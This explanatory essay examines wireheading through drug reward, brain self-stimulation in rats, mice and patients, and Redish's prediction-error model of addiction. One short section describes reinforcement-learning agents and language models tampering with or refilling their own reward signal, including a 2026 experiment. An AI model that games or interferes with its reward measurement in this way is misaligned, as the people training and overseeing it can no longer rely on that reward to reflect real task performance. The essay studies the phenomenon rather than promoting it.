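# Wireheading in humans: drug reward, delayed costs and what they show about agents driven by reward

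## What is wireheading, and when would drug use count as a case of it?

Wireheading means producing a reward signal directly, without the outcome that the signal normally tracks. A reward signal is an internal event that follows an action and makes that action more likely next time. Animals, people and some machines learn from such signals. In animals, the signal usually follows something useful, like food or sex. An electrode in the right part of the brain can trigger it without either, and it seems a drug can too.

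Drug use is therefore the usual human example. *Wireheading*, a page on the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, lists cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling as examples. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) repeats an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that wireheading is common in humans, citing substance addiction. But much the same chemistry is at work when a drug ruins one person's life as when it gives another a pleasant evening that they may have no great wish to repeat. Calling drug use wireheading can be a modest claim about that chemistry or a stronger claim that people lose control of what they do, and evidence for the first is not enough to support the second.

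### From a science-fiction story to machine learning

The idea goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work for electric current to certain parts of the brain. The American science-fiction writer Larry Niven applied it to humans in "The Organleggers", a story published in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and later as "Death by Ecstasy". The detective Gil Hamilton identifies an old friend who has starved to death in an armchair, grinning. A cord runs from the wall socket to a "droud", a device in the dead man's skull that feeds current to the pleasure centres of the brain. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) points out that people in this world blame current addicts for their own condition, because nobody gets a droud without knowing that addiction will follow. The story therefore includes both a free choice beforehand and a loss of control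 afterwards. Hamilton, however, cannot believe that his friend chose such a death, and suspects that somebody wired him up.

Niven usually gets credit for the word "wirehead" too, though the 1969 text may not contain it. Its opening pages, reproduced in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy*, describe the droud as "a current addict's transformer". A contributor to the Straight Dope message board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* browsed the rest and found only "current addiction", but later found "wirehead" in another Gil Hamilton story, from 1973. Programmers also use the word to mean "hardware hacker", according to the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, and probably borrowed it from the science fiction.

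Later writers extended the term beyond wires. The LessWrong page applies it to any method that produces "counterfeit utility", meaning a good feeling that fails to achieve what we value. It quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who treats human pleasure as a kind of gauge for utility and notes that it depends on neurochemicals, which people can manipulate.

Computer scientists then applied the word to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, described the problem as an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which the agent interferes with the measurement of reward, from the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed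 but is a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

Sugar and alcohol offer a human parallel to this distinction. A well-fed person tastes sugar accurately, although more sugar does them no good. Alcohol acts directly on the brain's circuits, which looks more like tampering with the measurement. The parallel is only rough, because alcohol also contains more calories per gram than glucose.

### Three things that go by the name of reward

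A teacher with a class the next morning is deciding on a Tuesday evening whether to open a bottle of wine. If she drinks, a reward signal, which is an event in her brain that she can't observe directly, will make her more likely to open a bottle next Tuesday. She will probably also feel pleasure, such as warmth or relief from the day. The outcome she values is what she would choose for herself on reflection, which might be a relaxed evening or a clear head in the morning.

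The three mostly occur together, which is presumably why one word has served for all of them, but they can also occur separately. The LessWrong page mentions evidence that reward is distinct from pleasure, so a wirehead might feel driven to continue without feeling happy. Pleasure and value can also diverge. *Pleasure and Addiction* (Kennett, Matthews and Snoek, 2013) draws on interviews with 69 people about how addiction had affected their lives and what they valued. Most valued the pleasure of the drug, and one said, "If I could use successfully I would," but this did not mean that they valued an addicted life.

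Some theorists of choice use "reward" even more broadly, for whatever a chosen option offers. The psychiatrist George Ainslie holds that a person must always take the option with the greatest expected reward. Kennett and colleagues object that, if every intentional act aims at reward by definition, then "she drank for the reward" means only that something motivated her to drink. That seems right, so when someone explains drug use by reward, it is worth asking whether they mean the signal, the feeling or the valued outcome.

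### Some terms for drug use

Reinforcement occurs when a consequence of a behaviour makes that behaviour more frequent. A reinforcer is anything whose delivery has this effect, whether or not it gives pleasure. If the teacher opens wine more often because the first glass stops her worrying about work, wine is a reinforcer for her even if she dislikes the taste.

Tolerance means that the same dose has a smaller effect after repeated use, so a drinker may need two glasses to feel the ease that one used to bring. Physical dependence means that the body has adapted to a drug, so stopping it causes withdrawal. It can occur without addiction. For example, a patient who has taken morphine for weeks after an operation may sweat and ache on stopping but have no desire to keep taking it.

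Addiction is harder to define without taking sides on whether it is compulsive. *A history of addiction through the six editions of Kandel’s Principles* (Santiago-Martinez, Hertog and colleagues, 2026) found no explicit definition in that leading neuroscience textbook before the 2012 edition, which defines it as "compulsive drug use despite significantly negative consequences". The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's definition, quoted in *Addiction and Moralization*, also includes compulsion. But if addiction is compulsive by definition, no study could show that addicted people choose to use drugs. A more neutral definition is persistent drug use despite serious harm, usually with craving and failed attempts to stop.

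The diagnostic term "substance use disorder" covers more people than "addiction" does. A diagnosis requires only two of eleven symptoms within a year, and six or more make the disorder severe. According to *Addiction as a brain disease revised* (Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues, 2021), scientists and clinicians typically use "addiction" to mean the moderate and severe cases, though nobody has fixed the exact threshold.

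Delay discounting is the fall in the present value of an outcome as its delay grows. The teacher gives tomorrow's headache less weight at eight in the evening than she will at seven the next morning. Her discount rate, *k*, measures how steep that fall is, so a higher *k* means that she gives delayed outcomes less weight.

### What "hijacking" asserts

The reward system is the set of brain circuits, many of them using dopamine, that support motivation, learning from reward and pleasure. Neuroscientists often write that food and sex "activate" this system while drugs "hijack" or "usurp" it. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, collected examples from highly cited reviews. In one of them Roy Wise calls addiction a recent phenomenon, which had to wait for controlled fire, the hypodermic syringe, and the cork and bottle. Hagen and colleagues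 complain that most drug researchers treat the hijacking idea as a truism when they could be testing it. Their own target is its evolutionary premises, but the metaphor runs together at least three claims about drug users, each open to test:

1. Drugs trigger the reward signal without the outcome that the signal tracks.
2. The signal then drives behaviour against the person's own valuation.
3. Costs and alternatives no longer matter to the person's drug use.

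To show that a drug triggers the reward signal without the outcome the signal evolved to track, we need evidence both that the signal rises and that the outcome is absent. The rise is well documented. *Sense of agency and addiction* notes that virtually all addictive drugs increase dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. But food also activates this system, so the rise alone doesn't show that the outcome is absent.

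Evidence that the drug brings a matching benefit would count against the claim, and Hagen and colleagues think there may be some. Nicotine and THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, act against parasitic worms, and smokers adjust their smoking to keep the level of nicotine in their blood roughly steady. They hypothesize that the brain evolved to regulate its intake of small doses of plant toxins because those doses did some good. The support for this is suggestive at best. The hypothesis also barely applies to the teacher's wine, since alcohol comes from fermentation and is not a plant's defence against being eaten.

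Suppose the teacher still thinks, as she opens the bottle, that drinking tonight is a mistake, but she drinks anyway, gets little pleasure from it, and does the same most evenings. That pattern would support the claim that the signal drives her behaviour against her own valuation. If she drank only when she thought it worthwhile, that would count against the claim.

The timing of the judgement matters. If someone decides at lunch not to drink wine that evening, prefers to drink it at eight and regrets it the next morning, her valuation has changed twice. Her regret alone is weak evidence of hijacking, because she acted on the valuation she held when she poured.

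Researchers learn about people's valuations mostly by asking them, and the answers are open to dispute. The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu distrust what addicted people say about lost control, because stigma makes enjoyment the worst thing they could admit to. Kennett and colleagues reply that drug users may be ambivalent, and that what they tell their friends is not obviously truer than what they tell a doctor. The drug users Kennett and colleagues interviewed talked freely about pleasure, but they also said it had faded over the years while their resentment grew at what drug use had done to other things they cared about. These accounts fit the claim that people come to act against their own valuations, but they do not settle what anyone valued at the moment of use.

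Whether costs and alternatives still matter is easier to test, because an experimenter can change them. The experimenter could double the price of the wine, or offer the teacher an evening out with friends. If costs and alternatives no longer matter to her, she should drink the same amount either way. So far the evidence is strongly against the claim that they stop mattering entirely. Hagen and colleagues note that most laboratory animals with a rewarding alternative, such as sweetened water or company, choose it over the drug. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* describes a treatment that offered cocaine users cash for abstaining, along with education about drugs, and kept them off the drug for longer than a 12-step programme did. Even Heilig and colleagues, who defend the view of addiction as a brain disease, accept that people whose drug use seems compulsive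 can still be sensitive to alternatives. It may still be true that addiction weakens the effect of costs, so that it takes a larger cost to change behaviour. Testing that means measuring how large a cost it takes, in addicted people and in others.

### How the claims come apart

If the teacher drinks one glass on Fridays, the alcohol triggers her reward signal although she has gained nothing that the signal evolved to track. But she enjoys the glass, would defend it if asked, and skips it when she has to drive. Nothing overrides her valuation, and she gives harms and risks as much weight as ever.

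Other combinations are possible. She might drink every night against her judgement, yet stop at once if she learned she was pregnant. Or she might value drinking above everything else and feel no inner conflict, so that no realistic price or alternative would make her stop.

A recent machine experiment shows the same separation in agents that only learn from reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave learning agents a satiation signal, a reward for being "full", which they could refill themselves. The agents wireheaded in both tasks, even though the total reward available from the signal was capped. Although the signal no longer tracked the outcome, a modest penalty for refilling was enough to bring the agents back to the task.

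The Friday glass counts as wireheading by the definition at the start, at least to the extent that the wine works by triggering the signal. It is a mild case, and it gives no reason to expect anything like the man in the armchair. By the LessWrong definition, it isn't wireheading if the teacher values an hour of ease for its own sake, because the wine then gives her something she values. The definitions differ because the first depends on what evolution or design made the signal track, and the second on what the person values.

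### The rival account

On the choice account, drug use is voluntary behaviour that responds to costs, benefits and alternatives, even in addiction. *Conceptualizations of Addiction and Moral Responsibility* contrasts this account with the brain disease model, which holds that repeated drug use changes the brain so that a hijacked reward system governs motivation. The paper notes that several authors now place addiction somewhere between the two.

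As Kennett and colleagues describe it, Ainslie and the psychologist Gene Heyman explain in steps why people keep using a drug after the pleasure has faded and when it does them serious harm. Early use is so rewarding that people come to expect too much from the drug. They also discount distant rewards steeply, so health or a job next year matters little to them compared with using the drug tonight. Heavy use then makes other activities less enjoyable. As a result, the drug can remain the most rewarding option immediately available even when it is no longer very rewarding. This explanation doesn't assume that the person is wise or happy, and a choice theorist can agree that they would do better in the long run by stopping.

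Foddy and Savulescu go further and deny that there is any principled reason to call addicted use irrational. They see addictive desires as strong but ordinary appetites. In their view, drugs differ from sugar or gambling only because they act directly on receptors involved in pleasure, usually with a more intense effect. They accept something close to the claim that drugs trigger the signal directly, but reject the rest. Dopamine measurements cannot decide between their view and the hijacking account, because both predict the same rise.

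The choice account would gain support if people changed their drug use when prices, rewards or responsibilities changed. It would count against the account if people kept using a drug when something they themselves judged better was immediately available. A choice theorist could explain any such case by saying the drug held some hidden reward, but then no observation could count against the theory. Testing it therefore requires an independent measure of the reward, such as how much pleasure the person reports.

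The result may also depend on which people are studied. Kennett and colleagues suspect that the two camps apply the word "addict" to different people. Many heavy users stop when they take on new interests and responsibilities, and the choice account describes them well. Clinicians mostly worry about a smaller group who do not stop. A diagnosis that requires two of eleven symptoms can include both groups.

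## What do animals and people do when they can stimulate the reward system directly?

Brain stimulation is the closest anyone has come to Niven's droud, and it is a cleaner test than any drug. Wine comes with a taste, calories and often company, but current through an electrode has none of these, so an animal that works for it must be working for the effect on its brain. Researchers have let many rats and mice, and a small number of people, control the stimulation themselves. Nearly all of the people were ill.

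### Olds and Milner's rats

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, watched a rat with an electrode in its brain wander around an open field, and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last burst. He then repeated the bursts only there, and the rat kept returning. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then reported that rats would work to deliver the current themselves. Nobody confirmed where that first electrode was, but Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, note that an X-ray placed its tip in or near the septal area, a region towards the front of the brain.

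*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the test. The rat sits in a small box with a pedal. Stepping on the pedal sends current to one point in its brain for half a second at most, and the rat must let go and step again to get more. The rat gets no other reward for pressing, and the current flows only when the rat turns it on. Because the pedal lies in front of the only opening in the box, every rat presses it by accident, about 25 times in the first hour and five times or fewer in each hour after that. Rats pressed 200 times or more in the first hour when the current was rewarding, and only two or three times in the whole experiment when it was punishing.

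By this comparison the current is a reinforcer, although we can't tell from press counts alone how it feels. The result depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. In one early survey of 76 electrode positions, rats worked for current at 36, avoided it at 11 and showed no clear preference at the rest. They pressed about 200 times an hour at sites near the front of the forebrain and 7,000 times an hour at the best sites further back.

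Olds worried that pressing might be a compulsion brought on by the small box, so he and his colleagues also put the pedal at the end of a maze. The first run of each day was informative because the rat had not yet received any current. It took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. The rats had evidently learned where the current was and were going to get it.

### What rats gave up for the current

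To find out how much pain a rat would accept, the experimenters used a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid in between. The rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross the grid for three more at the other. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation endured far more painful shocks to the feet than rats running for food after 24 hours without any. Olds judged the drive to be, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. Pain still mattered to the rats, though, because they stopped crossing once the experimenters had raised the shock high enough.

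Olds wrote in 1956 that a hungry rat often ignored food in order to stimulate itself. Rats have also gone without food to the point of starvation in experiments that offered food and stimulation together for only a limited time each day. The popular claim that rats with a lever starve to death exaggerates these results by leaving out the time limit, which matters a great deal. Suppose a rat has access to both food and the lever for one hour a day. If it prefers the next half-second of current to the next mouthful throughout that hour, it misses a day's food without ever weighing current against starvation. With food in the cage around the clock, the same preference might only delay a meal. The experiments show which reward rats choose when the two compete minute by minute, but they do not show that a rat would starve if food were always available.

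Olds left some rats with the pedal for a day or two. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps to regulate hunger, kept pressing until they were exhausted. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain behaved differently. One pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but still only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours, which looks like ordinary satiation.

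Rats also do not always seek as much current as they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that both delivered stimulation, one raising the current slightly with each press and the other lowering it. Two rats, tested for four and six hours, kept the current within a fairly narrow range by switching between the levers. An animal that simply maximised the signal would presumably have stayed at the lever that raised the current, unless high currents had unpleasant side effects.

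### Mice that stimulated their own dopamine neurons

Electric current excites whatever lies near the tip of the wire. Rats press especially hard for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract of nerve fibres. Pallikaras and Shizgal argue that the current there mostly excites fast, well-insulated fibres that don't use dopamine. Researchers long thought that stimulating these fibres was rewarding because they in turn excite dopamine neurons. Pallikaras and Shizgal now favour a model in which the two kinds of neuron influence behaviour by separate routes that later converge. If they are right, the rats' pressing is weaker evidence about dopamine than many accounts assume.

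Researchers can avoid this problem by putting a light-sensitive protein into dopamine neurons alone, then firing those neurons with a laser through an optical fibre. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, did this with mice at the University of Geneva. Over 12 daily sessions, the mice could press a lever for up to 80 laser stimulations in two hours, and they soon took all 80 within the first hour. They pressed much less if they were injected with cocaine beforehand, and higher doses had a larger effect. This suggests that the cocaine was already supplying some of what the laser supplied, and it is some of the more direct evidence for treating drug use and brain stimulation as the same kind of thing. A month after their last session, mice pressed eagerly for a light that had accompanied the laser,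 although the laser was now off.

The researchers then ran four more sessions in which every third stimulation came with a half-second electric shock to the feet, and a new cue warned the mouse that the shock was coming. They counted a mouse as resistant if it gave up less than 20% of its stimulations and as sensitive if it gave up more than 80%. Other mice went through similar training for cocaine or for sugar.

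| Reward | Mice tested | Resistant | Sensitive | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser stimulation of dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 | 1 |
| Sucrose | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

Later studies also found this split. UNIGE's *Drugs of abuse* (2018), a press release on a follow-up study at the same university, reports that 60% of mice persisted and 40% quickly stopped. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026) describes the same two groups. For cocaine, *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (2022) reports 8 resistant mice and 27 sensitive ones, so the resistant share was again 23%.

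The zero for sucrose in the table is largely a product of the study's design. Pascoli and colleagues set the shock to completely suppress pressing for sucrose in mice that had as much ordinary food as they wanted. The result gives a rough measure of the shock's strength, which was enough to deter a well-fed mouse from seeking a treat. The comparison between laser and cocaine is more informative because the shock was the same for both, though the laser also acts faster and the sessions differed in length. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that stimulating dopamine neurons selectively may be much more addictive than any drug.

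Even so, almost a third of the mice stopped pressing for the laser to avoid a mild shock. During training, they had pressed just as much as the mice that persisted. They had also worked about as hard in a test that kept raising the number of presses per stimulation, so the persistent mice did not obviously value the laser more. But by the end of training, the persistent mice pressed more often than the others in the few seconds before the laser came on. Pascoli and colleagues interpret this as impatience that develops with use.

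The persistent mice also had more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in judging rewards. When the researchers damped those neurons in a new group of 16 mice, 5 persisted, compared with 14 of the same mice without the damping. The damped sessions always came first, so experience may explain part of that change, but 5 of 16 (31%) is also well below the 68% that persisted in the first experiment.

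The mice that kept pressing may have learned less from the punishment, rather than taking it into account and pressing anyway. In a small experiment, *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (2026), researchers used a drug to activate rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were first learning that one lever brought shocks. On later days without the drug, these rats went back to the punished lever sooner than untreated rats and took many more shocks. Something similar could have happened in the Geneva mice, whose dopamine neurons were also firing while the experimenters punished them.

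The mice may also be a poor model of human addiction in one respect. Lüscher and colleagues (2020), in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, point out that persistence in the laser experiments goes with stronger control from the cortex, whereas much of the evidence from human addiction and other animal studies points to habit and weaker control. They suggest that distinguishing between seeking a drug and taking it might reconcile the two views.

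### People with a switch

The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients from the 1950s onward and gave some of them a box with a button to stimulate their own brains. His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients who reported stimulating some parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. This makes it harder to infer pleasure from how often a rat presses a lever, since the rat can't explain why it presses.

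Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19, who had depression, suicidal thoughts and a history of drug abuse. According to Heath's 1972 report, the stimulation produced feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. B-19 protested whenever the staff took the self-stimulation box away, and pleaded to press the button a few more times. Heath also used the stimulation to try to change the man's sexual orientation, and as part of this attempt arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute. Accounts differ on whether this was a purpose of the implant from the start. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* says Heath implanted the electrodes for other reasons and added this aim later, while *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) lists it among the original aims.

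*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, which relays sensory signals. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it for those. She ran the stimulator at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but never brought her to orgasm. At her worst she did this all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, tampered with the device to get more current, and kept going through several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, but each time she demanded the device back after a short break. Over the last two years the report covers, she had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely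 inactive.

Of all the human cases, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that the signal drives behaviour against a person's own valuation. She evidently judged that she should use the device less, and she asked others to hold it. But the report doesn't establish what she thought when she demanded it back. Her valuation may have changed by then, as it does for the drinker who decides at lunch to stay sober and thinks differently at eight. It is also uncertain how the current worked. The electrode was not in one of the usual reward sites. Stimulation also weakened the left side of her body, impaired her verbal abilities and raised metabolism in both halves of her brain, so it did more than send a reward signal.

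A milder case comes from Parkinson's disease, which surgeons sometimes treat with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure involved in movement. *Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan et al., 2006) describes a patient who discovered that he could get a "morphine-like" euphoria by switching the device off and on, and began stimulating himself for the feeling. According to Mind Hacks, he grew quite fond of it.

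### Was it pleasure?

The title of the 1954 paper used only the term "positive reinforcement". Two years later Olds wrote about "pleasure centers in the brain", and the phrase came into common use. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, still credited the two men with having "brought pleasure into the brain". Olds became less sure, and in his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that it was still an open question whether the rewarding sites had anything like pleasure in common.

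Berridge and Kringelbach think that most of these electrodes produced "wanting", the brain's motivational pull towards a reward, without "liking", its pleasure response. Their argument began with an experiment that Berridge ran with Elliot Valenstein in 1991, in which stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times as much as usual. To test whether the current made food taste better, Berridge and Valenstein watched the rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape or shake their heads at bitter ones. During stimulation, the rats showed no sign of enjoying sugar more. They licked their lips no more than before and, if anything, gaped more.

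That result concerns food, and the current could still have been pleasant in itself. Berridge and Kringelbach therefore reread the human reports and found that the claims of pleasure came mostly from the experimenters' descriptions and seldom from the patients' own words. Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt good. It also made B-19 want sex more instead of replacing it. Depressed patients with modern electrodes in the nucleus accumbens usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. When stimulated, one remarked that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral, and he went the next day. Another said she would like to take up bowling again. A woman with a subthalamic electrode went on shopping binges, but as the stimulation continued she grew tense and hostile and came to believe that her sons were plotting against her.

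This reading is plausible and probably right about many electrodes. It is weaker on B-19, because a missing quotation is thin evidence about what he felt, and Heath did write that B-19 had feelings of pleasure. The Parkinson's patient's euphoria also sounds like pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that people may mistake strong "wanting" for enjoyment, which would explain such reports, but the same argument could be used to dismiss any report of pleasure. Testing it would require a sign of pleasure that doesn't depend on what the patient says, like the rats' facial expressions. Berridge and Kringelbach do leave open that some electrodes cause real pleasure, and they have no doubt that some relieve pain or distress, which would be reason enough for a patient in chronic pain to use the dial.

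An agent can work hard to trigger a signal without enjoying it, even if this interpretation of particular patients is wrong. A wirehead may therefore not feel the pleasure suggested by the grin on Niven's dead man.

### What a few patients can show

At least one woman with a stimulator used it all day even though it did her great harm, and some patients stimulated themselves often without getting pleasure from it. A single good case is enough to show that such behaviour is possible, but these cases don't show how likely it would be in anyone else.

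Doctors tend to publish cases that surprise them. A patient who gets an implant for tremor and uses it only to control the tremor is unlikely to be written up, so published cases can't be used to estimate how common dramatic responses are. Some accumbens patients could not tell whether their device was on, which suggests that a dramatic response is far from automatic.

The patients were also unusual before they received electrodes. Heath's patients lived in institutions, where people have few other sources of reward, and B-19 had already abused drugs. The woman in Portenoy's report had chronic pain. Any of these circumstances could make the button more attractive or harder to stop pressing, and there was no comparison group to separate their effects from that of the current. The reports don't mention any experimenter offering these patients money, company or an outing in place of the button,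 so they don't show whether alternatives would have mattered.

The animal experiments give better evidence on this point because they have numbers and controls. But they don't justify saying that anyone given such a switch would be unable to stop using it. Even in the conditions most favourable to compulsive use so far, where a laser activated the dopamine neurons directly, 10 of 34 mice stopped when pressing began to hurt a little.

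### Does the effect wear off?

Brain stimulation seems to produce much less tolerance than many drugs do, at least at strong settings. Rats given an hour a day with the pedal usually pressed at a steady rate throughout the hour, for as many days or months as Olds tested them. One rat gave the same pattern of responses to a range of currents every day for eight months. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice also kept pressing for dopamine stimulation within a session, whereas pressing for food declines with satiation. When the researchers changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their pressing rate to match, as if to keep their intake steady.

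Some evidence does point to tolerance. Farakhor, Shalchyan and Daliri (2019), in *Adaptation effects of medial forebrain bundle micro-electrical stimulation*, found that rats pressed less on the third day of training than on the second. They saw similar declines at some current settings and none at others. Two days of rest did not restore the pressing, so they attributed the decline to adaptation rather than fatigue. But they started with six rats, lost one, and tested some settings on only two, so this is at best a hint that tolerance can occur. Portenoy's patient tampered with her device to get more current, which could have been because of tolerance or because she had always wanted more.

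A faster kind of fading is better supported. Rats often switch off a long stimulation they started, then start it again. Either the current becomes unpleasant after a while, or its effect weakens and a pause restores it. The Parkinson's patient who became euphoric by switching his device off and on may have found the same thing.

Continuous brain stimulation for severe depression provides evidence about longer-term effects. Pallikaras and Shizgal cite patients whose relief lasted, and who relapsed quickly when the current stopped and recovered when it resumed. This would be hard to explain if patients developed strong tolerance to the stimulation. However, prolonged controlled trials have not yet shown a clear advantage over sham stimulation, and relief from depression is a different effect from the one that keeps a rat pressing a lever.

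The rats in Olds's laboratory pressed a lever thousands of times an hour, for months, to stimulate their brains, and the reward showed little sign of fading. So persistent reward-seeking doesn't require tolerance, the need for larger doses to get the same effect. Tolerance may change a heavy drinker's reasons for drinking, but a reward whose effect stays the same can control an animal's behaviour just as strongly.

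## Do drugs corrupt the brain's learning signal?

Cocaine seems to reproduce some of the laser's effect on the Geneva mice, but much less precisely. It spreads through the whole brain, takes seconds or minutes to arrive, and acts on more than dopamine. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, nevertheless proposed that much of addiction could arise because drugs produce a learning signal that the brain can never correct. This is the most precise version of the hijacking idea, and several laboratories have tested it. The results mostly count against it, although there is better evidence that drugs disturb learning in other ways.

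### How drugs raise dopamine

When a neuron releases dopamine, a protein called the dopamine transporter soon pumps most of it back in. Cocaine and methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin) block the transporter, so the dopamine stays outside the cell and keeps acting. Amphetamine enters the neuron, drives dopamine out of the packets that store it, and makes the transporter run backwards, so dopamine leaks out even when the neuron isn't firing.

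Other drugs mainly change how much the dopamine neurons fire. Opioids such as heroin quiet the inhibitory neurons that normally hold dopamine neurons back. Nicotine activates receptors on the dopamine neurons themselves and on some of the cells that excite them. Alcohol also makes dopamine neurons fire more, but it acts on many targets, so its main mechanism is less clear.

Drugs affect dopamine neurons in different ways, which matters for any theory that they imitate a natural signal. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* that cocaine slows the firing of dopamine neurons, partly because the extra dopamine activates receptors that inhibit them. Nicotine, by contrast, strengthens the short bursts of firing that normally follow an unexpected reward. Cocaine's appeal also doesn't depend simply on how many dopamine transporters it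 can block. In *Cocaine reward and locomotion stimulation in mice with reduced dopamine transporter expression*, mice with far fewer transporters than usual still developed about as strong a preference as ordinary mice for a chamber where they had received cocaine.

### Why the speed of delivery matters

People who smoke or inject a drug tend to become addicted more often than people who swallow or snort it. Manza, Tomasi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural circuit selective for fast but not slow dopamine increases in drug reward*, studied the effect of a faster dopamine rise by giving 20 healthy adults methylphenidate by mouth in one session and by injection in another. They chose doses that block roughly 70% of dopamine transporters by either route. Brain scans showed no significant difference in the overall rise in dopamine, but the rise was much faster after the injection. Nineteen of the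 20 reported feeling high after the injection, compared with 13 after the pill. Activity in two brain regions, the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, rose only after the injection.

*Time-varying SUVr reflects the dynamics of dopamine increases during methylphenidate challenges in humans* links the intensity of the high to how soon dopamine peaked. Cocaine shows a similar pattern. Manza and colleagues cite a study in which cocaine reached its peak effect in 1.4 minutes when smoked, 3.1 when injected and 14.6 when snorted. Smoking produced the strongest high, even though all three routes blocked dopamine transporters equally. The route may also change where dopamine rises in the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine. According to *A positron emission tomography study of nigro-striatal dopaminergic mechanisms underlying attention*, oral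 amphetamine has more effect in the upper striatum and injected amphetamine in the lower striatum.

Knowing that a drug raises dopamine, or even by how much, isn't enough to tell whether it is addictive. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate tablets to children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but the same drug is addictive when people inject it.

One possible reason is that a fast rise makes the brain learn more about the sights and sounds that accompany the drug. Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011), in *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, tested this with rats that gave themselves cocaine injections lasting either 5 or 90 seconds, each paired with a visual cue. After 24 sessions, both groups would press a lever just to see the cue, and found it about equally rewarding. Speed may therefore matter for some other reason, such as the intensity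 of the experience.

### Learning from prediction errors

Suppose that a tone always comes shortly before a drink of juice. The first time, a thirsty monkey expects nothing when it hears the tone, so the juice is a surprise. After many repetitions the monkey expects the juice, and getting it teaches the monkey nothing new. The prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. A simple rule uses this error to update the expectation:

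new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

If the learning rate is 0.1, the juice reward is 10 and the tone's value starts at 0, the first error is 10, which raises the value to 1. The second error is 9, which raises it to 1.9. The steps get smaller as the value approaches 10, where the error is zero and learning stops. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is −10 and the value falls to 9.

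Temporal-difference learning extends this rule to chains of events. The learner assigns a value to each situation, or "state", and updates it on moving to the next one. Redish writes the error, δ, as

δ = γᵈ [R(next) + V(next)] − V(current)

Here R is the reward on entering the next state, V is the value of a state, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and d is the delay. The learner then adds the learning rate times δ to the value of the current state. Because δ includes the next state's value as well as its reward, value spreads backwards from the juice to the tone, and from the tone to whatever reliably comes before it. This lets an animal learn a long sequence of actions that brings reward only at the end.

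Dopamine neurons behave much as this rule would suggest. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes how they first fire in a burst when an unexpected reward arrives. After a cue has been repeatedly paired with the reward, the burst moves to the cue and fades at the reward. When an expected reward fails to arrive, the neurons briefly fire less. Many neuroscientists therefore think that short bursts of dopamine carry δ. In this theory, the signal corrects an expectation, so it is not the same as pleasure.

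### A surge that expectation can't cancel

A natural reward stops producing an error once the animal fully expects it. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expects it. Redish modelled this by adding a surge, D, and setting a floor under the error:

δ = max{γᵈ [R(next) + V(next)] − V(current) + D, D}

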